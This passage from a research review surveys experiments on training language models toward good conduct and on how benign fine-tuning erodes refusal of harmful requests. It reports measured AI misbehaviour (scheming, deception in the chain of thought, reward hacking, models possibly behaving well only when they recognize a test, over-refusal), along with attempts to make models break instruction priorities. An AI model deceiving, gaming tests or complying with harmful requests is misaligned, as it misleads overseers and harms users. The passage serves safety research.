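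This control shows that the trait data need not include coding to improve conduct in coding. It is less informative about variety in general, because the conversations were narrow in subject but could still differ in the conduct they called for. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test how many of the fifteen traits were necessary. One prominent result, a 3.7-point rise in the score on a general test of misalignment (from 0.840 to 0.877), was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

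*Changing the score*

In the third control, the researchers kept the full set of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the original trait model improved significantly on seven. Exposure to difficult ethical situations was therefore not enough, and the gains depended on the reward criteria. But the general criteria may also have been less detailed than criteria written for each conversation. A stricter control would use equally detailed criteria about something unrelated to good conduct, such as style.

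The study reports no repeats with new seeds, and its error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs. An unusually poor baseline could therefore have made all the trait models look good, but this is less likely because the helpfulness model scored about the same as the baseline.

### How much of the gain came from refusing

The trait model refused more often than the baseline, both on the alignment tests (23.9% vs. 13.2%) and in everyday conversations (2.7% vs. 1.5%). To see whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared scores only on prompts that neither model refused. The trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110.

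That average overstates how much remains on the outside tests. Seven of the 20 measured the trained traits themselves, with an average gain of 0.199. The average for the other 13 was 0.061, and the results varied widely:

| Test | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait model | Gain when neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
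| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in the chain of thought | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

Refusals cannot account for the improvement in coding, because the trait model refused less than the baseline there. For scheming and deception in the chain of thought, almost none of the gain remains when refused prompts are excluded. Some of those refusals may have been the right response, and excluding them may also remove the most revealing prompts. Still, for a developer who wants a model to complete a task honestly, these two gains are smaller than the headline figures.

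The gains were also smaller on realistic prompts. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from actual use of OpenAI's models. The trait model did better on 14 of these, and its average gain over all sixteen was 3.6 points. This implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the sixteen tests to check whether the model behaved well only because it recognized an artificial test. The improvement on real prompts is evidence against that as a full explanation, but because the gain was smaller there, test recognition could still be a partial one.

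### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

Trait training made the model harder to prompt into bad behavior. A prompt to give poor medical guidance lowered the baseline's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to give careful medical help raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

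The evidence from harmful fine-tuning is weaker. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice and then measured their conduct on other subjects. The misalignment score fell by 0.08 for the trait model and by 0.36 for the comparison model. But the comparison model had received none of this reinforcement learning, whereas the baseline in the prompting test had received as much as the trait model. Any long period of reinforcement learning might have made the trait model harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this, although a later paper by Khursheed and colleagues describes the baseline as matched in computing power. The evidence does not include a test of the same harmful fine-tuning on the baseline trained only on standard data.

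### Whether 5% is a useful target

The main experiments and appendices include only two shares of trait data, 0% and 5%, so 1% might have worked as well and 10% better. The study also doesn't give the number of conversations, so readers can't convert the share into a count.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did vary the share, for the norm of admitting ignorance. They trained four models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of about 40,000 problems with versions that lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. "I don't know" earned 1 on an unanswerable problem and 0 on a solvable one. The approximate rates at which two of the models admitted ignorance, averaged over three sets of unanswerable questions, were:

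| Share of unanswerable problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 1% | below 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 80% | 15% |
| 30% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |

The reward itself can explain why 1% did so little. Let s be the share of unanswerable problems and a the chance that the model answers correctly when a problem is solvable. Suppose the model notices a sign that is L times as common in unanswerable problems as in solvable ones. The odds that the problem is unanswerable are then L·s/(1 − s), and "I don't know" earns more on average than an answer when

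L > a(1 − s)/s

If a is 50%, L must exceed 49.5 at a share of 1%, but only 4.5 at 10% and 1.2 at 30%. A model that recognizes flawed problems only roughly may therefore need a larger share, which fits the smaller model's result. At a share of 50%, L needs to exceed only 0.5, so admitting ignorance can earn more reward than answering even when the problem looks solvable. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% at that share.

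The same calculation suggests why trait training could work at 5%. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the rest of the data penalized the target habit, since "I don't know" received no reward on solvable problems. By contrast, answering truthfully about medicine doesn't lower the model's reward on a standard coding problem. If the team with 20,000 ordinary examples used them as prompts, a 5% share would be about 1,050 norm prompts and a 10% share about 2,200, but neither number would suit every norm.

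Training on mathematics also generalized to factual questions. With a 10% share, Qwen2.5-7B admitted ignorance on 94% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%. However, all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored even higher. Every training problem also came with an instruction to admit ignorance, and the habit may depend on that instruction.

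For refusal, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) varied the share of harmful requests among 2,000 prompts from 10% to 90%. Larger shares made a 1.5-billion-parameter model safer, but the model also refused more harmless requests and reasoned less before answering. When all the prompts were harmful, the model learned to collect the reward by refusing everything. Adding harmless requests that looked harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe. The share made little difference in supervised fine-tuning or preference training on the same prompts, so a ratio that works for one training method may not suit another. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that removing general reasoning problems from a safety mix damaged general ability without improving safety.

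### Variety and transfer in other experiments

A narrow norm can also generalize from simple tasks. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflict, such as the developer's over the user's. The tasks were simple enough for a short program to score, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word. During training, another model kept writing new prompts to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule and tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini. This keeps the prompts difficult as GPT-5-Mini improves, which avoids groups of responses that all pass.

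Average performance on 16 tests, including some with unfamiliar tasks and attacks, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. To prevent needless refusals, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that was not confidential. The model's score on similar requests rose from 79% to 100%, but its score on an outside test of over-refusal went from 91% to 90%. They used several kinds of task but didn't compare them with a narrower set, so the experiment doesn't measure how much variety helped. Kutasov and colleagues provide more direct evidence that variety matters in reinforcement learning, since they found a small gain from adding unused tools and more varied system prompts.

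No independent team appears to have repeated OpenAI's trait experiment. In the closest outside test, Khursheed and colleagues trained the much smaller gpt-oss-20b on a constitution of five rules through documents, fine-tuning and then 60 steps of reinforcement learning. In that last stage, 16 of the 58 prompts in a typical step (about 28%) were about the constitution. The trained models cheated less than the original on one test of reward hacking, but about as often on another. Lying decreased after the first two stages but returned almost to its original rate after the third. Two of the three models also took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original when acting as agents. The share of norm training was more than five times OpenAI's, but the benefits were much less consistent. The smaller model or the narrower set of rules, two of which concerned cheese and loyalty to America,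 might explain the difference.

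## How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

Training usually continues after a model has learned to refuse. For example, a company might fine-tune a finished chat model on its own support emails or on code in its house style. Researchers call this benign fine-tuning if the data have no harmful content and the aim is to add a skill or style, but it can still weaken refusal.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave an early demonstration that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, two widely used sets of general instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and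 OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that scored 5, the most harmful.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more epochs did not always do so. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these categories less well, although an imbalance in the pretraining data could have the same effect.

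Benign fine-tuning data contains no refusals, so N, the number of refusals, is zero in the earlier formula for the net push toward refusal, N·r − G·h. For a given number of ordinary examples, G, the net push then depends only on h, the average push of an ordinary example toward answering. Later experiments suggest that h varies greatly with the kind of ordinary data.

### Results from 138 fine-tuned models

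In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues published a much larger test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five datasets. Three contained instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which covers programming). The other two were GSM8K, which contains math word problems, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions.

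Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples and 200 training steps. The researchers repeated every combination of model and dataset with three seeds, which gave 120 models. They made another 18 by full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, using two of the models and the three instruction datasets. An automated judge labeled the responses to 288 harmful requests, and a second judge agreed with it about compliance 98.1% of the time. The harmful compliance rates were:

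| Model | Before | Instructions, LoRA | Mathematics and medicine, LoRA | Instructions, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% | not tested |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% | not tested |
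| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% | not tested |

Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rises by at least 10 percentage points. They report Qwen3-30B-A3B separately because, unlike the others, it is a mixture-of-experts model. In the other seven models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rises in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. MedQA never weakened refusal, and GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

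Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did on the same datasets. Compliance with harmful requests also varied by seed. For a given model and dataset, the three LoRA runs differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. After training on Code-Alpaca, for example, Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

### Whether the model can still tell harmful requests apart

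Fine-tuning could raise harmful compliance in two ways. The model might stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but refuse less often. Qi and colleagues had suggested forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as possible causes, but tested neither. A refusal rate cannot show whether a model still makes the distinction, so Cao and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity.

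At each layer of its network, a model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula for reading one property from this list. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the list, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. The probe classifies the request as harmful if the score s is above a threshold. The researchers fitted probes to each original model using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then tested them on 288 new requests of each kind.

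They then froze the probes, applying the same weights and threshold to every fine-tuned version of the model. A new probe for each version might have found the distinction in a different part of the list, which would show only that the information was still somewhere in the model. The frozen probe tests whether the information is still in the same place and form.

A chat model receives the request followed by a few fixed markers that open the assistant's turn. The researchers applied their probes at the end of the request and again at the last marker, where the model computes the first word of its answer. They measured how well each probe separated the two kinds of request as

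d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

At the end of the request, all 138 fine-tuned models kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, models that still refused kept a median of 87%, while models with weakened refusal kept 38%. In the models with weakened refusal, the difference between the mean scores fell to 53% of its original size and the spread grew by 30%. Together, these two changes would reduce the separation to about 41% of the original (0.53 / 1.30), so they explain most of the loss.

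After fine-tuning, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed in place. The requests that a model then fulfilled had usually moved furthest. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful one is 1, a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca, and the model answered it. A request about stealing personal information stayed at about 1, and the model still refused. Both requests kept their high scores when measured at the end of the request.

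*What this says about forgetting*

These results are strong evidence that the models had not simply forgotten which requests were harmful. The evidence is weaker on requests from datasets that the probes had not seen, where models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. The near-perfect results on the main test therefore came partly from the probes' familiarity with the style of its sources.

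It is also unsurprising that information about harm survives fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues point out that probes can find it even in base models, which have had no safety training. A model can represent a request as harmful without any tendency to refuse it.

The cause of the weaker refusal is still unknown. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The shrinking signal before the answer might cause the model to comply, or it might only reflect a decision the model reached some other way. In the original models, the probe before the answer also flagged 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 1–6% at the end of the request. This probe seems to measure the inclination to refuse more than harm itself, so the decline in its signal may partly be the same change in behavior measured another way.

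Some change at this position is normal, because fine-tuning on any answers trains the model to produce different first words. A control probe that detected long requests also lost separation there, keeping 58% in models with weakened refusal and 72% in the rest. But the harm probe followed the loss of refusal much more closely. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the harm probe's median separation had already fallen to 50% after 25 steps, when harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

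A team could use the frozen probe to rank several fine-tuned versions of one model without generating or grading any answers. It would not work for comparing different models. Some Gemma versions kept only 42–50% of the separation, but their harmful compliance rose by no more than 8 points. Qwen3-32B kept 57–76%, even though its harmful compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. The experiments did not include fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and the conclusions about refusal don't cover models that reason before they answer.

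### Is refusal a fragile last step?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, offer a more specific explanation. On their account, a model that has had safety training contains a pathway that turns information about harm into a refusal, and benign fine-tuning disrupts the end of this pathway. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave some copies extra training on 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. They then fully fine-tuned every copy on 100 examples from Alpaca, with the following effect on harmful compliance:

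| Extra safety examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 63.6% |
| 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 72.4% |
| About 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 0% → 67.5% |

Even 10,000 extra safety examples gave little protection, and none in Qwen. A model that refuses every harmful request on a test can therefore lose most of that behavior after fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary examples.

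But this fine-tuning was harsh. It used five epochs, small batches and a learning rate 2.5 times the one Qi and colleagues mainly used for Llama-2, and it also lowered the released Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left that model at 2.4% harmful compliance, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%, so LoRA seems to delay the damage more than prevent it.

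To find where the change occurs, Guo and colleagues copied a model's internal activity from before benign fine-tuning into the fine-tuned version, one layer at a time. They measured the margin by which the model preferred words that begin a refusal over words that begin compliance. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the original margin.

This is weaker evidence for a fault in the final layer than it appears, because the model computes its next word directly from that layer's activity. Copying that activity should restore nearly the whole margin wherever the change began. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, models that lost refusal began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, so the final layer may pass on a change that starts earlier.

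Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. In one part of the final layer, sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after benign fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They interpret this as damage to the refusal pathway, but the rise could also result from the model refusing less. If a model assigns a refusal probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the refusal's score is 1 − p. Their sensitivity measure depends on the square of this gradient, which is 0.0001 when p is 99% and 0.64 when p is 20%. This doesn't explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers, so the measurements may still be evidence of where the change is concentrated.

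In another test, which needed no further training, the researchers made the damaged models begin each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. This fits the idea that the models could still refuse. But an opening apology leads naturally to a refusal for almost any request, so the result would have been more informative if the researchers had also tested harmless requests.

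*How safety training might create the weakness*

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how refusal forms. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each request combined a task with an object, because a task such as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but harmful with "a bomb". They applied three kinds of safety training and compared the weights before and after. They ran similar analyses on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

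Safety training added a small change ΔW to the existing weights W. For harmless requests, ΔW had almost no effect on the model's internal activity. For harmful requests, it pushed the activity in directions that W had rarely produced, so the two kinds of request formed separate clusters. The researchers could also adjust the strength of the change by using

W + αΔW

The model behaves as it did before safety training when α is 0 and as it did afterwards when α is 1. Raising α above 1 made models more resistant to disguised harmful requests.

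If refusal depends on a small addition to the weights, later training could cancel part of that addition with little effect on the model's other abilities. This would resemble lowering α and would fit the observation that refusal weakens while information about harm survives. However, Jain and colleagues did not test benign fine-tuning, so this is only a plausible link between their work and the later results.

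### Which harmless data do the most damage

The contrast between instructions and mathematics in the work by Cao and colleagues had a precedent in *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). That study fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on seven datasets with definite correct answers, including multiple-choice questions, sentence completion and mathematics. With the usual prompt format for each dataset, compliance with harmful test instructions stayed at 0%. One dataset had almost 100,000 examples, so the amount of training data alone does not determine the damage.

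Eiras and colleagues contrast this with the 16.1% and 12.1% that Qi and colleagues found for Alpaca and Dolly. The two studies used different test prompts and judges, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but Cao and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one test for all datasets. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on Alpaca teaches a model to begin a helpful answer whenever it receives an open-ended instruction, and harmful requests often have that form. Learning to choose an option in a multiple-choice question has little in common with learning to answer such requests.

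*Examples that resemble harmful ones*

Harmless examples of the same general kind can also differ in how much they weaken refusal. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) compared harmless examples by how closely they resembled harmful ones in the model's internal activity or in the weight changes they would cause. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and tested it on 520 harmful instructions, using five seeds. A random set from Alpaca led to 13% harmful compliance, while the set that most resembled harmful examples in internal activity led to 71%. Fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, which has tens of thousands of examples, led to 34.6%, so 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones can weaken refusal more than the full dataset does.

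He et al. found that the examples that weakened refusal most were often lists, bullet points or mathematics, and that random sets of mathematics problems did more damage than random sets of general instructions. Eiras et al. got conflicting results for mathematics with a version of the same Llama model. Differences in training may explain part of the conflict, since He et al. trained on few examples for five epochs and Eiras et al. trained on full datasets for one. Cao et al. found that whether GSM8K weakened refusal depended on the model, so a team can't safely assume that mathematics data is harmless because it did no damage to another model.

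*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) proposes that outliers, harmless examples unlike the rest of the data, do a disproportionate share of the damage. If a few unusual examples were the whole problem, a team could simply remove them. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that each of two earlier ranking methods rated least damaging. The resulting harmful compliance rates were:

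| Extra safety examples | Random examples | Ranked by resemblance to harmful data | Ranked by outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Fine-tuning on the least damaging examples usually did less harm than fine-tuning on random ones, but every model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. He and colleagues had much more success with Llama-2, which complied with 3.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. Filtering may therefore help protect some models, but it cannot replace testing after fine-tuning.

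*Similarity to the original safety data*

The safety examples a developer used earlier may also matter. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained their own chat models from the Llama-2 base models so that they could control the safety training. From 7,774 safety examples, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar to a later fine-tuning dataset, the same number of the least similar, or a random set. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries.

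| Safety examples, Llama-2-7B | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000, most similar | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| 1,000, random | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 1,000, least similar | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 5,000, most similar | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000, random | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000, least similar | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The safety examples least similar to the later fine-tuning data gave the most durable refusals in each comparison. The researchers hypothesize that refusal learned from a narrow range of examples is more likely to collapse when the later data resemble those examples, and that less similar safety examples make refusal less prone to overfitting. But on Alpaca the advantage over the most similar set was only 3 to 5 points, no larger than the typical difference between seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The gap reached 10.3 points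 in some other comparisons, including one with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on SAMSum.

SAMSum also complicates the division between instructions and tasks with correct answers. Fine-tuning on SAMSum weakened refusal about as much as fine-tuning on Alpaca did, even though SAMSum has reference summaries. Its answers are free text, so the form of the answer may matter more than whether the task has a correct one.

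The number of safety examples had a larger effect than their similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained on all 7,774 safety examples complied with 32.3% of harmful requests, compared with 55.3% for the model trained on none. Before that fine-tuning, the model trained on all 7,774 had complied with only 3.3%. Hsiung and colleagues reduced harmful compliance further by also mixing safety examples into the later fine-tuning data.

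## How much safety data preserves refusal during later fine-tuning

Hsiung and colleagues mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data, which a team can do even when it starts from a finished model. A developer that controls the original safety training can also try to make refusal more durable, so that later fine-tuning needs fewer safety examples or none.

### Mixing safety examples into the later data

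In the study that first showed that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful compliance rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered it to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still far above the original rate.

In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which types of safety examples reduce harm the most. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues. A classifier sorted the safety examples into refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmless requests. When the researchers added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

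They then had a language model label each example with a category of harm, and drew equal numbers from every category. The table shows the rate of compliance on a test of disguised harmful requests. Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples | Share | Random | Balanced by category | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
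| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

With 150 examples, choosing refusals balanced across categories lowered harmful compliance by a quarter compared with choosing examples at random, but with 500 the difference was less than one percentage point. Based on interpolation between the rows, matching 150 selected examples would take only about 200 random ones. Balancing the categories without selecting refusals helped less, which fits the weak effect of topic variety that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found.

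The paper's headline result is a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data. This appears to compare 100 selected examples with none, and 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. At 150 examples, selected examples reduced the average harm score by about 20% compared with random ones.

Adding more safety examples had diminishing returns. Doubling the number of random examples from 500 to 1,000 lowered harmful compliance by only 1.6 points. Pham and colleagues also found that the models refused noticeably more of XSTest's safe prompts as the number of safety examples increased. A team that already has 500 refusals might therefore do better to add contrast examples than more refusals.

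The main experiments seem to have used the base version of Llama 2, which had no prior safety training, so they measure how well safety examples teach refusal more than how well they preserve it. In a smaller comparison using 100 selected safety examples, the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.57 for the base version of Llama 3 and 0.70 for the chat version. A finished chat model probably needs fewer safety examples, but the comparison did not include a chat model fine-tuned without any.

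### Why a stock refusal is quickly learned and quickly lost

The wording of the original refusals may affect how well they survive later fine-tuning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary requests, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of responses. The paper calls the refusals outliers because the pretrained model would rarely produce them and they hardly depend on the request.

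To see how models learn refusals, researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions. They paired the harmful requests with one fixed refusal, one fixed unrelated sentence, or a response written for each request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast. Within roughly 100 steps it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful requests it had not seen.

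The model matched the individually written responses much less closely, but this doesn't show that it learned less from them, since no model could predict the exact words of a response it had never seen. The comparison between the two fixed sentences is more informative, and suggests that the model learned the refusal much as it would learn any arbitrary phrase.

The researchers also measured how much training on each kind of response would change the weights of the model's output layer. They used the same four harmful requests each time and did not update the model between measurements.

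| Response | Loss | Size of gradient | Similarity to the stock refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Written for each request | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

If the loss is averaged over tokens (words or parts of words), as is usual, the model gave each token of the stock refusal a typical probability of about 0.1% (e^−6.74). For the individually written responses, it was about 29% (e^−1.23).

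The large gradient explains why a model learns a stock refusal quickly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the refusal is easy to lose because the model has only attached one unusual phrase to harmful requests. Later training could then replace that phrase without changing much else. A response that explains the particular danger uses language the model already produces, so later training should be less likely to overwrite it.

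The gradients are consistent with this account but do not prove it. They come from a single batch and do not separate the effect of wording from that of length. A long response may have a lower average loss partly because improbable words make up a smaller fraction of it.

### Training on natural responses

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called NEST (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets) to replace stock refusals:

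1. They took the chat version of the model they wanted to train and told it to analyze why each request was harmful and respond accordingly.
2. With these instructions alone, 93.9% of Llama's responses still began with a standard refusal. The researchers therefore weakened the chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples and suppressing the internal activity associated with refusing.
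3. The weakened model wrote the safety responses, only 0.2% of which began with a standard refusal. The researchers removed empty or malformed responses and checked a sample from each category of harm.
4. They fine-tuned the base model on 1,000 harmful requests with these responses and 9,000 ordinary instructions.

They skipped the second step for Mistral because its chat version had no safety training. To test durability, they fine-tuned each resulting model on another 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows harmful compliance before and after this later fine-tuning, averaged over three seeds. A response counts as harmful compliance if a judge scored it at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness.

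| Base model | Stock refusals | Chat model's usual responses | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Natural responses gave the lowest final rate of compliance with harmful requests in every model, but all three models still complied with more than half of them. The method therefore reduces the need for safety examples in later training but doesn't eliminate it.

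In Qwen, the advantage of natural responses came from a safer starting point, since harmful compliance rose by 29.9 points after training on them and by 25.6 after training on stock refusals. The evidence for better retention is clearer in Llama, where harmful compliance rose by 25.5 points with natural responses and 38.0 with stock refusals. Using the chat model's usual responses instead of stock refusals produced more than half of the final improvement in each model, and this simpler change doesn't require weakening the chat model first.

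Pham and colleagues found that refusals are the most useful safety examples, but their refusals were not stock phrases. One declined to help with stealing from Starbucks, explained that theft can have serious consequences and suggested legal alternatives. Their finding and the results above are both consistent with a recommendation to train on responses that clearly decline and address the particular request.

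Other tests were less favorable to natural responses. On XSTest, the Llama model trained on natural responses refused 75.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 76.0% for the model trained on stock refusals. On another set of harmful requests, 5.2% of the natural-response model's answers contained highly specific harmful details, compared with 4.0% for the stock-refusal model. These differences are small, but they show that the safety gain depended on the test.

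The retention advantage extended to later training on mathematics. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama's refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural responses and from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same dataset rarely weakened refusal in finished chat models. One possible reason for the difference is that these Llama models had learned to refuse from only 1,000 examples.

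*Choosing between safe responses*

Zhang and colleagues also applied their idea to preference training, where it helped less. For each prompt, they sampled 50 responses from the model and used separate scores for helpfulness and harm to choose a better and a worse one. Mistral complied with almost no harmful requests after preference training on either their pairs or the standard ones. After it was then fine-tuned on Alpaca, it complied with 71.3% with their pairs and 75.4% with the standard ones.

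In a further test with a model called Alpaca-7B, the researchers varied how they chose the preferred response from the safe ones:

| Choice of safe response | Harmful compliance before later fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| The method's own rule | 13.3% | 60.8% |
| Most probable under the original model | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Least probable under the original model | 12.9% | 65.8% |

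The most probable responses gave the worst result before later fine-tuning and the best one after it. This supports the idea that safety training lasts longer when the responses use familiar language, although the method's own rule did no better than chance. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, improbable responses were also associated with a larger loss of safety. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 across the pooled settings, so probability is at most a rough way to screen safety examples.

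### Raising the share in the original safety training

The amount of later training affects how much refusal survives. When Zhang and colleagues varied it from 1,000 to 10,000 Alpaca examples, the smallest amounts did little damage. Harm rose fastest over a middle range, then leveled off.

They also tested whether a larger share of safety examples in the original training would make refusal last longer. They kept 1,000 natural responses and reduced the ordinary instructions from 9,000 to 4,000, 1,000 and 250, which raised the share from 10% to 20%, 50% and 80%. They then fine-tuned the Mistral and Qwen models on Alpaca as before.

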